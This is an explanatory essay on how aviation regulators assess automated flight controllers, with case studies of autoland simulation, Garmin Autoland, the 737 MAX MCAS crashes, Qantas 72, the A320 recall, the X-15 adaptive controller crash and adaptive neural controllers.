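EASA requires an analysis, for example by simulation, that combines the variables according to their own distributions, so applicants need not assume a bell curve. The flight tests then show whether the simulation is valid. Engineers can compare a real landing with a simulated one in the same wind, at the same weight and on the same beam. If the two agree closely enough over a hundred varied landings, engineers can simulate the millions of landings that nobody could fly in tests.

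EASA limits how far an applicant may extrapolate from flight tests. The tests should reach the full steady wind used in the simulation, but winds that strong may not occur during the test period. An applicant may therefore ask EASA to accept four landings in at least 80% of that wind, provided that they match the simulation and show adequate margins. For a 15-knot crosswind, that means at least 12 knots.

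EASA allows less reliance on simulation the higher the airport, even though the physics of thinner air is well understood. An applicant who has tested at sea level may use simulation to support approval up to 5,500 feet. Approval at 8,000 feet requires tests at 5,000 feet or higher, and approval at 10,000 feet requires tests at 9,000 feet or higher. At 11,000 feet, EASA gives no credit for simulation.

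Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel (2016) ran such a simulation for a light aircraft in *Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System*. They modelled the aircraft, its actuators and its sensors, and took the wind model from the European rules. Ordinary random sampling would need about eight million simulated landings to estimate a probability of one in a million to within about a third. They instead used subset simulation, which starts with 500 random landings and keeps roughly the worst tenth. It then generates 500 more from the region of conditions that produced the worst ones, and repeats the selection. After six rounds, about 3,000 runs in total, it reaches landings with a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

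At that probability, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway at touchdown was 2.5 degrees and the bank angle was 3.6 degrees, each against a limit of five. But for this evaluation Mumm and colleagues had capped the mean wind at 5 knots, and they had not yet varied the aerodynamics or most of the sensor errors. They said that stronger winds and these other uncertainties still needed study. The computation of the tail was sound, but it covered only light winds. Any certified figure of this sort depends on its wind model in the same way, since simulated landings can't show the effect of a kind of gust that the model omits, however many the computer runs.

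The landing case therefore only partly supports the argument's first condition, an analyzable control law. An engineer can calculate the stability of pitch hold with a few lines of algebra, but Mumm and colleagues explain that the failure probability for landing has no closed solution because the whole system is too nonlinear and complex. Their sampling method needs no prior knowledge of how the system works, so in principle it could produce the same kind of estimate for an opaque controller. An explicit control law still helps, for instance because engineers can see where it changes mode and look there for problems that random sampling might miss. The software must also still meet the traceability requirements. But the one-in-a-million figure depends mainly on the bounded task and the model of the environment, because engineers need a precise box to define a miss and a wind distribution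 to estimate how often one occurs.

### An autopilot that chooses the airport

Garmin's Emergency Autoland lands a small aircraft when its pilot can no longer fly. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three types certified with the system in 2020: the Piper M600, the Daher TBM 940 and the Cirrus Vision Jet. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot does not respond after erratic flying or an automatic emergency descent. It then picks an airport, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine.

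Garmin also used explicit rules for choosing an airport, though this is a different sort of task from following a beam. The software weights factors such as fuel, runway length, weather, terrain and whether the airport has a control tower, then ranks the options. Garmin had its test pilots vet the choices, according to Twin & Turbine's *Garmin Autoland*. The engineers interviewed for Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot* started by asking how pilots make this decision, and the result includes complex decision trees. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, says an explainable algorithm chooses the airport and describes the whole system as deterministic. Control laws handle the approach, the flare and the landing roll. None of these accounts mentions a learned component. Garmin declined to tell The Air Current the software's assurance level.

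The task stays bounded largely because the system ignores much of what a pilot would consider. It lands only at airports with a published satellite-guided approach. According to the FAA, it does not check notices of closed runways, watch for other traffic or follow a controller's instructions, and it may land against the flow of other aircraft. If it loses the GPS signal, it flies straight ahead until the signal returns. It cannot abandon a landing and try again.

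Garmin obtained approval at a lower standard of reliability than airliner landing systems must meet. Phil Straub, who heads the company's aviation division, told The Air Current that a requirement of 10⁻⁹ would have kept the system out of much of the light-aircraft fleet. Garmin argued that by the time Autoland is used, the emergency has already happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lone pilot collapses once in a million flight hours and that Autoland then fails one time in a thousand. Fatal flights from this cause would fall from one per million hours to one per billion, even though the equipment itself is far less reliable than that. The argument depends on people using Autoland only when nobody on board can fly.

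In Autoland's first real emergency, the only people on board were two pilots who could fly the aircraft themselves. On 20 December 2025, their King Air B200 lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the pilots put on oxygen masks and Autoland engaged automatically. It landed the aircraft near Denver while its radio messages announced that the pilot was incapacitated. The operator denied this, saying the crew had chosen to leave the system on because of cloud, ice, mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure, and had been ready to take over. Garmin confirmed the activation and the successful landing, and called it the first use in an emergency, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

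The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The crew relied on a pilot's legal authority to depart from the rules in an emergency, and the FAA told The Air Current that it was investigating. One safe landing provides very little evidence of reliability, because by the reasoning behind the rule of three it is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. The event shows that an operating domain can depend on people's behaviour, since Garmin and the FAA had assumed an incapacitated crew and that assumption failed on the first occasion.

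### Pilotless aircraft without machine learning

Reliable Robotics is adapting a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, to taxi, take off, fly and land automatically. A pilot will supervise, at first on board and eventually from the ground. The system is for everyday flights, so the company can't use Garmin's argument about emergency use and has to meet the ordinary standards.

Its chief executive, Robert Rose, explained the approach in a podcast interview, The Vertical Space's *#107 Robert Rose, Reliable Robotics*. The company worked with the FAA to scale down the airliner criteria for landing in zero visibility to a small aircraft. It treated an automatic takeoff as roughly a landing in reverse, and reused much of the landing standard for taxiing. The FAA had no rule for how closely an aircraft must follow the yellow line on a taxiway, so the company derived one. Rose argued that removing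 the pilot from the cockpit is a small step, because a pilot in dense fog can't see the runway to check the landing anyway. But an airliner's crew can still watch the instruments and abandon the approach.

In its first months the company listed possible technical solutions. It later crossed off those it could not see a way to certify, including neural networks that process camera or lidar images. Rose said that such algorithms are non-deterministic, though a frozen network need not be. Rose's stronger reason was that there is no precedent or accepted standard for showing that a company collected the right training data. An applicant can take a wind distribution from the authority's own guidance, but by Rose's account nobody has agreed on anything comparable for the images a camera might record. To detect other aircraft, the company chose radar, for which engineers can derive most of the design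 from physics once they know the required power and frequency.

Rose put it more bluntly to NBAA, the US trade association for business aviation: "We don't use AI on the airplane." By the end of 2025 the FAA had agreed to the project's certification basis, detailed plans and methods of showing compliance, Rose (2025) told a congressional subcommittee in *Statement of Robert W. Rose*. The company still had to submit hundreds of pieces of evidence. Alcock (2026) reported in April, in *Reliable Robotics Raises $160 Million For Autonomous Flight*, that it was aiming for certification in 2028.

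Wisk, which is developing an electric air taxi with no pilot on board, made a similar choice. Its *Autonomy, explained* states that autonomy "isn't artificial intelligence or machine learning" and describes the company's decision software as procedural and deterministic. People on the ground will supervise every flight and can send the aircraft new commands. The aircraft that Wisk hopes to certify first flew in December 2025 (Wisk, 2025).

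Both companies have a commercial reason to sound conventional, since they need approval from regulators and trust from passengers or customers. Their choices are good evidence that developers consider conventional software the quicker way to certification, but weaker evidence that a learned controller could not be made safe enough, because Reliable Robotics ruled out neural networks before anyone had tried to certify them on its aircraft.

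Jon Hanlon of Zipline, which delivers medical supplies by drone, told NBAA that fixed code that uses machine learning could fly an aircraft at least as safely as people do. He acknowledged that the industry still had to prove this for flights without protections such as thinly populated ground below and airspace separate from other traffic.

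## Boeing 737 MAX: a fully specified control law that failed

Regulators know how to assess explicit rules, but the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, shows that such an assessment can miss serious flaws. The logic of one of its control laws, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), fits in a few lines. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading. All 346 people on board the two flights died.

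### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and their housings have a different shape. Early in the design, Boeing found that the engines and housings tended to lift the nose when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the oncoming air meets the aircraft). If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. US rules do not allow the pull needed on the control column to get lighter as a stall approaches. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the first crash, Boeing needed MCAS to satisfy that rule. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the older 737 that pilots would need no simulator training.

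MCAS was separate from the autopilot and worked only while a pilot was flying by hand. It moved the horizontal stabilizer, the large tail surface that carries the elevator. Pilots "trim" an aircraft by setting the stabilizer so that the aircraft flies steadily with no force on the column. The law worked like this:

1. If the flaps are up and the measured angle of attack exceeds a threshold, which depends on speed, move the stabilizer nose-down by an amount calculated from the angle and the speed.
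2. When the angle falls below a second threshold, move the stabilizer back.
3. If a pilot presses the electric trim switches on the control wheel, stop and reset.
4. If the measured angle is still too high five seconds after the pilot releases the switches, start again.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, and it read only the sensor on its own side. Boeing also disabled a safeguard while MCAS was active. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back interrupts any nose-down movement of the stabilizer, but MCAS had to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling.

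In the original design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. Flight tests showed that this was too little near a stall at low speed, and in 2016 Boeing raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer can travel only 4.2 degrees nose-down from neutral, so two full activations without correction would take it to its stop. MCAS moved the stabilizer at about 0.27 degrees per second, so the longest activation grew from about two seconds to more than nine.

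### What Boeing assumed about pilots

For the normal range of flight, Boeing's safety assessment rated MCAS moving the stabilizer when it should not as a "major" failure, the middle class in the FAA's scheme. Because of that rating, Boeing did not have to trace every fault that could cause the movement. KNKT believed that such an analysis would have exposed the dependence on one sensor.

The sensor's record shows how much the rating mattered. Boeing reported 25 activations of the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. Most came from angle-of-attack failures. The activation rate was about one per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is a hundred times lower than the limit for a major failure, roughly equal to the limit for a hazardous one, and a hundred times higher than the limit for a catastrophic one. A catastrophic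 rating would have ruled out the one-sensor design whatever the failure rate, because no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe.

The "major" rating depended on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily notice the stabilizer moving and could hold the nose up with the column, without unusual skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the remaining force and, if the movement continued, follow a memorised procedure. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, which let Boeing count on a response within three seconds.

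Boeing's pilots tried the failure in a simulator, but the engineers produced it by moving the stabilizer directly. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, pointed out in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that a false angle-of-attack reading would also set off the stick shaker and produce warnings about airspeed and altitude, none of which the simulator pilots faced. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed the crew would trim out each movement.

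KNKT's account of the simulator tests is inconsistent. KNKT reports Boeing's statement that pilots tried the larger low-speed command and rated it minor, but concludes that no test let the stabilizer move the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the increase but did not update the stabilizer safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about it. The FAA accepted Boeing's proposal to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because crews were not expected to encounter it in normal operation.

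### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, an engineer fitted a Lion Air MAX with a replacement left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. On the next flight, MCAS activated 12 times in under four minutes before the crew switched off the electric trim with two cutout switches. They trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed in Jakarta. They did not mention the stick shaker or the switches in the maintenance log.

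Another crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning as flight 610. When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, well within the time Boeing had assumed. But the stabilizer moved for ten seconds before the captain used the trim switches, and when MCAS activated again, the captain took eight seconds to use them. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. Once they retracted the flaps, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain kept countering it, then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much nose-up trim the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little, and the force on the column passed 100 pounds, against a design limit of 75. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

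On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS activated twice, and the captain only partly reversed its nose-down trim. The crew set the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the switches were back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died.

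Investigators disagree about the second crew's role in the crash. Flightradar24 reports that the Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS in their probable cause. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the NTSB wanted to add the crew's inadequate use of trim and thrust, and argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The NTSB also concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off the sensor, and noted that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash. The safety assessment was still flawed, because even on the NTSB's account the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

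### Correct code, wrong requirements

On both flights MCAS did what Boeing had specified. KNKT found that its reliance on a single sensor "met all certification requirements", given incorrect assumptions about crews and an incomplete review of the cockpit warnings. Verification only checks a system against its requirements, so a program that relies on one sensor passes if its requirements specify that.

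Calculating stability margins would not have revealed the danger either, because the calculation is based on a working sensor. With one sensor reading 21 degrees too high, the measured angle of attack stayed above the threshold even after the nose was lowered, so MCAS started again after each reset.

Engineers could still have analysed the failure, because the rules were explicit. Suppose the stabilizer starts at neutral and MCAS moves it 2.5 degrees each time. A pilot who trims back all 2.5 degrees can continue indefinitely, but if the pilot trims back only 2 degrees, half a degree remains after every cycle and the stabilizer reaches its stop during the fifth activation. Engineers can work this out with a few lines of arithmetic, but only if they consider a pilot who doesn't fully reverse the movement.

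One part of the aircraft's software did contain an ordinary error. Boeing's requirements called for an alert on every MAX when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the display software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator. About a fifth of airlines had bought the indicator, and Lion Air was not among them. Boeing found the mistake in 2017, after deliveries had begun, and decided the fix could wait for a later update. KNKT listed the missing alert as a contributing factor because the alert would have helped both the pilots and the mechanics. Verification is meant to catch such mismatches between requirements and software, but neither Boeing nor the FAA caught this one before certification.

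### What changed before the MAX flew again

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. Boeing's revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and does not activate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It moves the stabilizer only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and never further than a pilot can overcome by pulling on the column. Boeing also corrected the disagreement alert and rewrote the manuals and training.

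With these changes, the design depends less on the crew responding promptly and completely. Boeing told KNKT that no "known or envisioned" failures would make the new version activate repeatedly. This assurance is limited, because the original assessment had also covered the failures Boeing envisioned.

The NTSB also recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they predict how pilots will respond, and that the FAA develop better methods for checking such predictions. It was concerned about other airliners too, because Boeing had used the same assumptions on all its models.

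### Qantas 72: three sensors and an unforeseen pattern

Comparing sensors requires an algorithm, which can also have a gap. The Airbus A330 has three units that supply its flight control computers with angle of attack and other data. On 7 October 2008, one of these units on Qantas flight 72, an A330 cruising at 37,000 feet, began sending brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the computers pitched the aircraft down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

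The algorithm was generally very effective at rejecting bad data, but it could not handle several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Testing would have been very unlikely to produce the pattern by chance.

According to *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008*, flight tests before certification had exposed a problem with the first version of the algorithm. Airbus introduced the weakness when it redesigned the algorithm to fix that problem, and reviews, simulation and further testing did not reveal it.

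After the accident Airbus redesigned the algorithm again, so that bad data from any one unit could not affect it. The ATSB never established what rare event triggered the spikes, but thought the unit's processor had probably attached the label for one measurement to the value of another. Because the algorithm was explicit, Airbus could protect the aircraft against the spikes without knowing their origin.

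### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising on autopilot in smooth air when it pitched down for four or five seconds. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025). *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators (BEA), says the pitch-down probably happened during a switchover between elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

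Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory. The problem potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the world's A320 family. EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight.

The computers at risk ran software version L104. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that Airbus had designed this update to protect against loss of control in flight. The fix was to reinstall the previous version, L103+. RNZ (2025) reported that this was a fairly quick software change on about two-thirds of the aircraft, while some of the others needed their older hardware reinstalled. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the fix.

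Investigators have not confirmed the cause. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre, reports that Airbus tested possible explanations on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except radiation. The centre considers a cosmic ray more likely than a solar particle, because no burst of solar particles was under way on 30 October. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026) still called the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor". It also allows airlines to install later approved versions.

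A contributor to a system-safety mailing list noted in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* that the FAA and EASA had long required protection against bits flipped by radiation. The contributor guessed that L104 had added a function without protecting the data it needed. If so, engineers had an adequate model of the hazard but failed to apply it to new software.

### Do these failures count against analysis?

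One reading is that mathematical analysis guarantees little, because its conclusions hold only if its assumptions do, and nobody can list every assumption. The MAX supports this reading, since Boeing had an explicit control law, a narrow task and a good model of the aircraft, but a poor model of its pilots.

On the other reading, the failures show the value of explicit rules, because engineers could find the fault and correct it in every aircraft. Qantas 72 is the best evidence for this, since Airbus could identify the pattern of spikes that the algorithm mishandled and redesign it to withstand that pattern. With an opaque controller, engineers could add the same spikes to the training data, but it would be much harder to show that a slightly different pattern was harmless.

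The A320 recall is weaker evidence, because reverting to an earlier version does not require understanding the newer one. An airline could do the same with a neural network if the manufacturer had kept an earlier version with a good service record.

The MAX also shows that a quick diagnosis may not prevent the next accident. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the repeated nose-down movements and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The directive was accurate, but it relied on pilots to recognise the failure and complete the procedure under pressure. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew used the switches but still crashed.

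The MAX arguably never met the third condition, because the crew was part of the environment and Boeing modelled them wrongly. But counting the crew as part of the environment makes the conditions much harder to check before approval. The FAA had accepted Boeing's assumptions about pilots, and analyzing the control law could not have shown that those assumptions were false. A simulator session might have, if ordinary airline pilots had faced a false sensor reading and all the alarms it triggered.

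## The X-15 and F-15: controllers that change in flight

MCAS followed the same rules on every flight, so investigators could use the flight recorder to reconstruct what it had done. A controller that changes its own settings in the air is harder to predict. The X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, had such a controller. It worked well on dozens of flights and then contributed to a fatal crash.

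A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to 45,000 feet and released it. The X-15 then climbed under rocket power, sometimes almost out of the atmosphere, and glided back to land after about 12 minutes. The air pressure available to its control surfaces could range from almost zero to nearly 1,900 pounds per square foot. The MH-96, a Honeywell controller fitted to the third of the three X-15s, did not need the airspeed and altitude measurements that gain scheduling would have used to select each set of gains.

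### How the MH-96 set its own gain

The MH-96 raised its gain until a small oscillation appeared, then held it there. When the controls grew more effective, as the elevator did at higher speed in the pitch-hold example, the oscillation appeared at a lower gain, so the MH-96 could adjust without knowing the airspeed. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe the mechanism:

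1. A filter passed only oscillations near the frequency at which the actuator loop would first become unstable.
2. A circuit turned the size of those oscillations into a voltage and compared it with a fixed reference.
3. If the oscillation was smaller than the reference, motors raised the gain. If it was larger, they lowered it.

The aircraft therefore responded to the stick in nearly the same way at almost any speed and altitude. This meant designing the actuator loop with a gain margin of nearly zero, whereas the 1975 military specification would normally require a factor of two.

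In practice the gain was usually somewhat lower than necessary, because turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and quick stick movements all contained some of the frequencies that the filter passed. This rarely mattered, since the aircraft handled acceptably even at the minimum gain.

Too high a gain was more dangerous. A large, slow signal could saturate the electronics and hide the small, fast oscillation that the circuit was supposed to measure. The motors then raised the gain past the stability limit, and the actuators swung back and forth at their maximum speed in a self-sustaining oscillation called a limit cycle. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so a limit cycle in pitch could leave no control in roll. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), this happened briefly on two flights.

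Otherwise the MH-96 had a good record. In 65 flights it had only two lasting faults that affected its performance. Technicians found eight other failed components that had made no difference in flight, partly because duplicate channels could raise their own gain when a partner failed. Outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, pilots rated the MH-96 clearly better than the fixed-gain controllers on the other two X-15s, and elsewhere they rated it about equal. In a simulator, engineers changed the aircraft's aerodynamics until nobody could fly it unaided, but pilots could still control it with the MH-96.

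The crash came on the 65th flight. By the rule of three, the 64 earlier flights without a fatal accident showed only that the risk was below about 5% per flight.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was to climb to about 250,000 feet and carry out several experiments. One used a motor-driven probe in a wingtip pod, which had not flown on a high-altitude flight before. NASA's managers had not required tests of such equipment in flight conditions because they did not consider it critical to flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the sequence of events.

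| Time after release (min:s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | The probe's motor begins arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 1:33–1:53 | Adams rocks the wings for an experiment, and the nose begins drifting to the right |
| 2:21 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2:36 | Ground control says the aircraft is on its heading |
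| 2:58 | Adams switches to a separate stick that works the control rockets directly |
| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The spin ends, leaving the aircraft in an inverted dive |
| 4:30 | The tail surfaces begin a limit cycle |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The arcing affected steering through the MH-96's gain. Where the air was too thin for control surfaces to work, the X-15 steered with small rockets. To save fuel, the third aircraft switched these on automatically when the average gain rose above 90% and off when it fell below 60%. This normally worked because a high gain meant thin air. But the electrical noise pushed the gain down, so the automatic rockets stayed off for most of the time that Adams needed them, and no indicator showed this. Thompson and Welsh add that the rockets happened to come back on each time Adams was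 due to perform a specific manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded and the fault was hard to notice.

When Adams took direct control of the rockets, he had to steer by an attitude indicator with two display modes. The indicator was in a mode pilots used only occasionally, and his responses were consistent with mistaking it for the normal mode. He turned the nose further from the direction of travel until, at about 240,000 feet, the aircraft was flying sideways and began to spin.

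During the spin, large control inputs and fast rotation hid the oscillation that would have lowered the gain, so the gain rose to its maximum. The spin stopped at about 120,000 feet. The gain should have dropped as the aircraft fell into thicker air, but in pitch it did not. The tail surfaces swept through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. Adams could no longer control the aircraft in pitch or roll, and at about 60,000 feet the forces on it exceeded its structural strength. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), the acceleration had incapacitated Adams, who died either in the breakup or when the wreckage hit the ground.

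### A dispute over the cause

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They simulated the X-15 with its MH-96 controller and modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, went into a spinning dive and developed a limit cycle, much as the real one had. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

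They then replaced the MH-96 with a new design built on an ordinary controller, with gains computed for ten points along the planned flight. An adaptive part compared the aircraft's motion with that of a reference model and adjusted its own parameters to reduce the difference. It ignored any error caused by a control surface reaching its limit, since changing the parameters could not correct that. The new controller came with a mathematical proof of stability. In the simulation it completed the flight, even though the weakened surface had no more effect than a healthy one moving six degrees either way.

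Dydek and colleagues concluded that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller, but their simulation does not support so strong a claim. The model had an engine, two tail surfaces and a rudder but no control rockets, and Adams had so little control at high altitude because he had lost automatic control of the rockets. A simple feedback rule replaced the pilot, so the simulation left out the possibility of misreading an instrument. The ten design points also lay along the intended path, while the real aircraft ended up spinning far from it. The results show that the new design copes better with a damaged control surface, but there is little evidence that the X-15 had one. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) described their analysis more modestly as an examination of "how and what if" scenarios.

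Later NASA investigators, Barshi and colleagues, put more weight on the rest of the system. They concluded that arcing in the untested equipment had set off the accident, and that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control had alerted Adams to the danger. Controllers had seen erratic data and acknowledged the warning lights, but kept telling him the flight looked good. The investigators thought he would very likely have survived if the controllers had ended the mission when the malfunctions became clear.

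Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* recounts that the original accident board suspected Adams was prone to spatial disorientation and recommended screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo. Barshi and colleagues treat that suspicion as speculation. They found no evidence that disorientation impaired his flying during the climb or the experiments, and attributed much of what followed to the display and an extremely high workload.

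These findings do not clear the MH-96. Barshi and colleagues attribute the final breakup to the limit cycle, which began after the aircraft came out of the spin. They think Adams could probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he changed sticks, as he was supposed to. Thompson and Welsh had reached a similar judgement in 1970. They did not blame the adaptive controller alone, because separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or faster actuators, would also have prevented the limit cycle. But the controller was supposed to work despite such compromises. They wrote that it "functioned as designed", but that its designers had not considered that combination of conditions and pilot responses. Investigators reached much the same conclusion about MCAS half a century later.

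Engineers understood the filters, amplifiers and motors that made up the MH-96, and they had understood the saturation problem since early in its development. But they had no way to derive the controller's behaviour for every sequence of gains, pilot inputs and disturbances that a flight might produce. A controller can therefore fail the argument's first condition, analyzability, even when people understand all its parts.

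### Neural networks on an F-15

In the 2000s NASA tested adaptive neural networks on a modified F-15 fighter in a project called the Intelligent Flight Control System, which aimed to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. In the later version, a conventional controller calculated the commands, and the network added corrections when the aircraft's response differed from that of a reference model. The network's weights kept changing in flight.

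The engineers used software to simulate failures, either by holding one horizontal tail surface still or by changing how the small forward wings moved so that the aircraft became less stable. With the tail surface held still, the network generally improved the response in pitch, but pilots tended to overcorrect in roll and set the aircraft rocking from side to side. NASA restricted the tests to part of the aircraft's range of speeds and altitudes and limited the network's corrections, and the pilot could switch back to the normal control laws. The flights showed that a network could learn in flight under these protections, but they were too few, and the simulated failures too specific, to show that it would help after real damage.

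### Why civil aviation kept them out

In 2008 Jacklin reported that the FAA had certified no adaptive flight controllers except those that use gain scheduling. Eight years later, Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that civil aviation had still not used adaptive systems. It is unclear whether regulators have approved any since.

One reason is that designers had little need for adaptive controllers. The fixed-gain X-15s handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6, and Thompson and Welsh advised designers to adopt an adaptive controller only if it had distinct advantages over a simpler one. Digital computers then made it easy to store large tables of gains. Adaptive control remained most attractive for damage and other emergencies that nobody could list in advance, which are also the hardest cases to certify.

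Jacklin reviewed 25 kinds of evidence and documentation called for by DO-178B, the predecessor of today's software standard, and judged that adaptive control made only six harder to provide. Source code and traceability, for instance, were no harder. The main difficulties were specifying what the controller should do and testing whether it did.

Nobody can write a complete specification for unforeseen damage. Engineers also lack a measure of how well an adaptive controller is performing, because gain margin and phase margin aren't meaningful while the gains are changing.

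Engineers must also show that the controller converges, meaning that its adjustable numbers, or weights, settle on suitable values quickly enough. A network needs at least six independent observations to determine six weights, and two sensors that always measure the same thing count as one. Once the controller has steadied the aircraft, the remaining changes in the measurements may be mostly sensor noise, and a network that fits its weights to noise can become unstable. Engineers can keep disturbing the aircraft slightly to give the network useful data, but this makes the flight less smooth. They can also stop the learning whenever the error is small. Jacklin considered such fixes hard to verify mathematically but fairly easy to try in simulation.

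Stability proofs help only partly. The usual method, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, looks for a quantity that acts like energy: it is positive whenever the aircraft is away from its intended state, and it never increases. Suppose that a disturbance x shrinks at a rate of ax, where a is a positive constant, and take V = x² as the energy. Then

rate of change of V = −2ax²

This is negative whenever x is not zero, so the system is stable. If a is 1 per second, the disturbance halves in 0.7 seconds. If a is 0.01, it takes 69 seconds, which could be far too long near the ground, but the proof is valid in both cases. Jacklin raised this objection and two others: the proof needs a mathematical model of the aircraft, which damage may make wrong, and many of the engineers who decide on certification would find the proof hard to follow.

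Simulation can include more realistic details, but the number of cases grows quickly with the number of variables. Trying five values for each variable takes 125 runs with three variables and almost ten million with ten. NASA developed a program that can find dangerous combinations in fewer runs by searching in the direction in which stability falls fastest. However, a search that finds no dangerous combinations does not prove that there are none.

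Some developers argued that ordinary software methods could satisfy every part of DO-178B. Jacklin agreed that they could write the required documents, but pointed out that the standard had no measure of whether those documents were adequate and that there was no earlier approval to compare them with. The absence of certified adaptive controllers is partly due to this lack of precedent, so it is weaker evidence against their safety than it may appear.

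Wilkinson and colleagues applied the objectives of DO-178C to one example of an adaptive controller. They concluded that adaptive systems differ so much that it was extremely difficult to say how the objectives applied to them in general, but that it was possible to say how they applied to a particular system. They also identified further objectives that might be necessary for the whole system, beyond its software. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015), Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues sorted adaptive and AI methods by type and identified the certification problems of each.

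According to Jacklin, engineers who cannot show that a controller is reliable in all conditions can either require less of it, so that they have fewer things to test, or add software that monitors it in flight.

### The Space Launch System: adapting within limits

NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket built for the Artemis missions to the Moon, has a controller with an adaptive part. The design of the adaptive part borrows concepts from the X-15, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. A conventional controller with scheduled gains steers the rocket, and the adaptive part only multiplies its commands by a number that is normally close to 1.

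The adaptive part is meant to protect the rocket if the engineers' model of it is wrong. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, give the example of a Conestoga rocket lost in 1995, whose designers had the wrong frequency for one of its bending vibrations. The controller and the bending rocket reinforced each other's movements until the steering system ran out of hydraulic fluid. VanZwieten and colleagues think an adaptive part like theirs might have prevented the loss.

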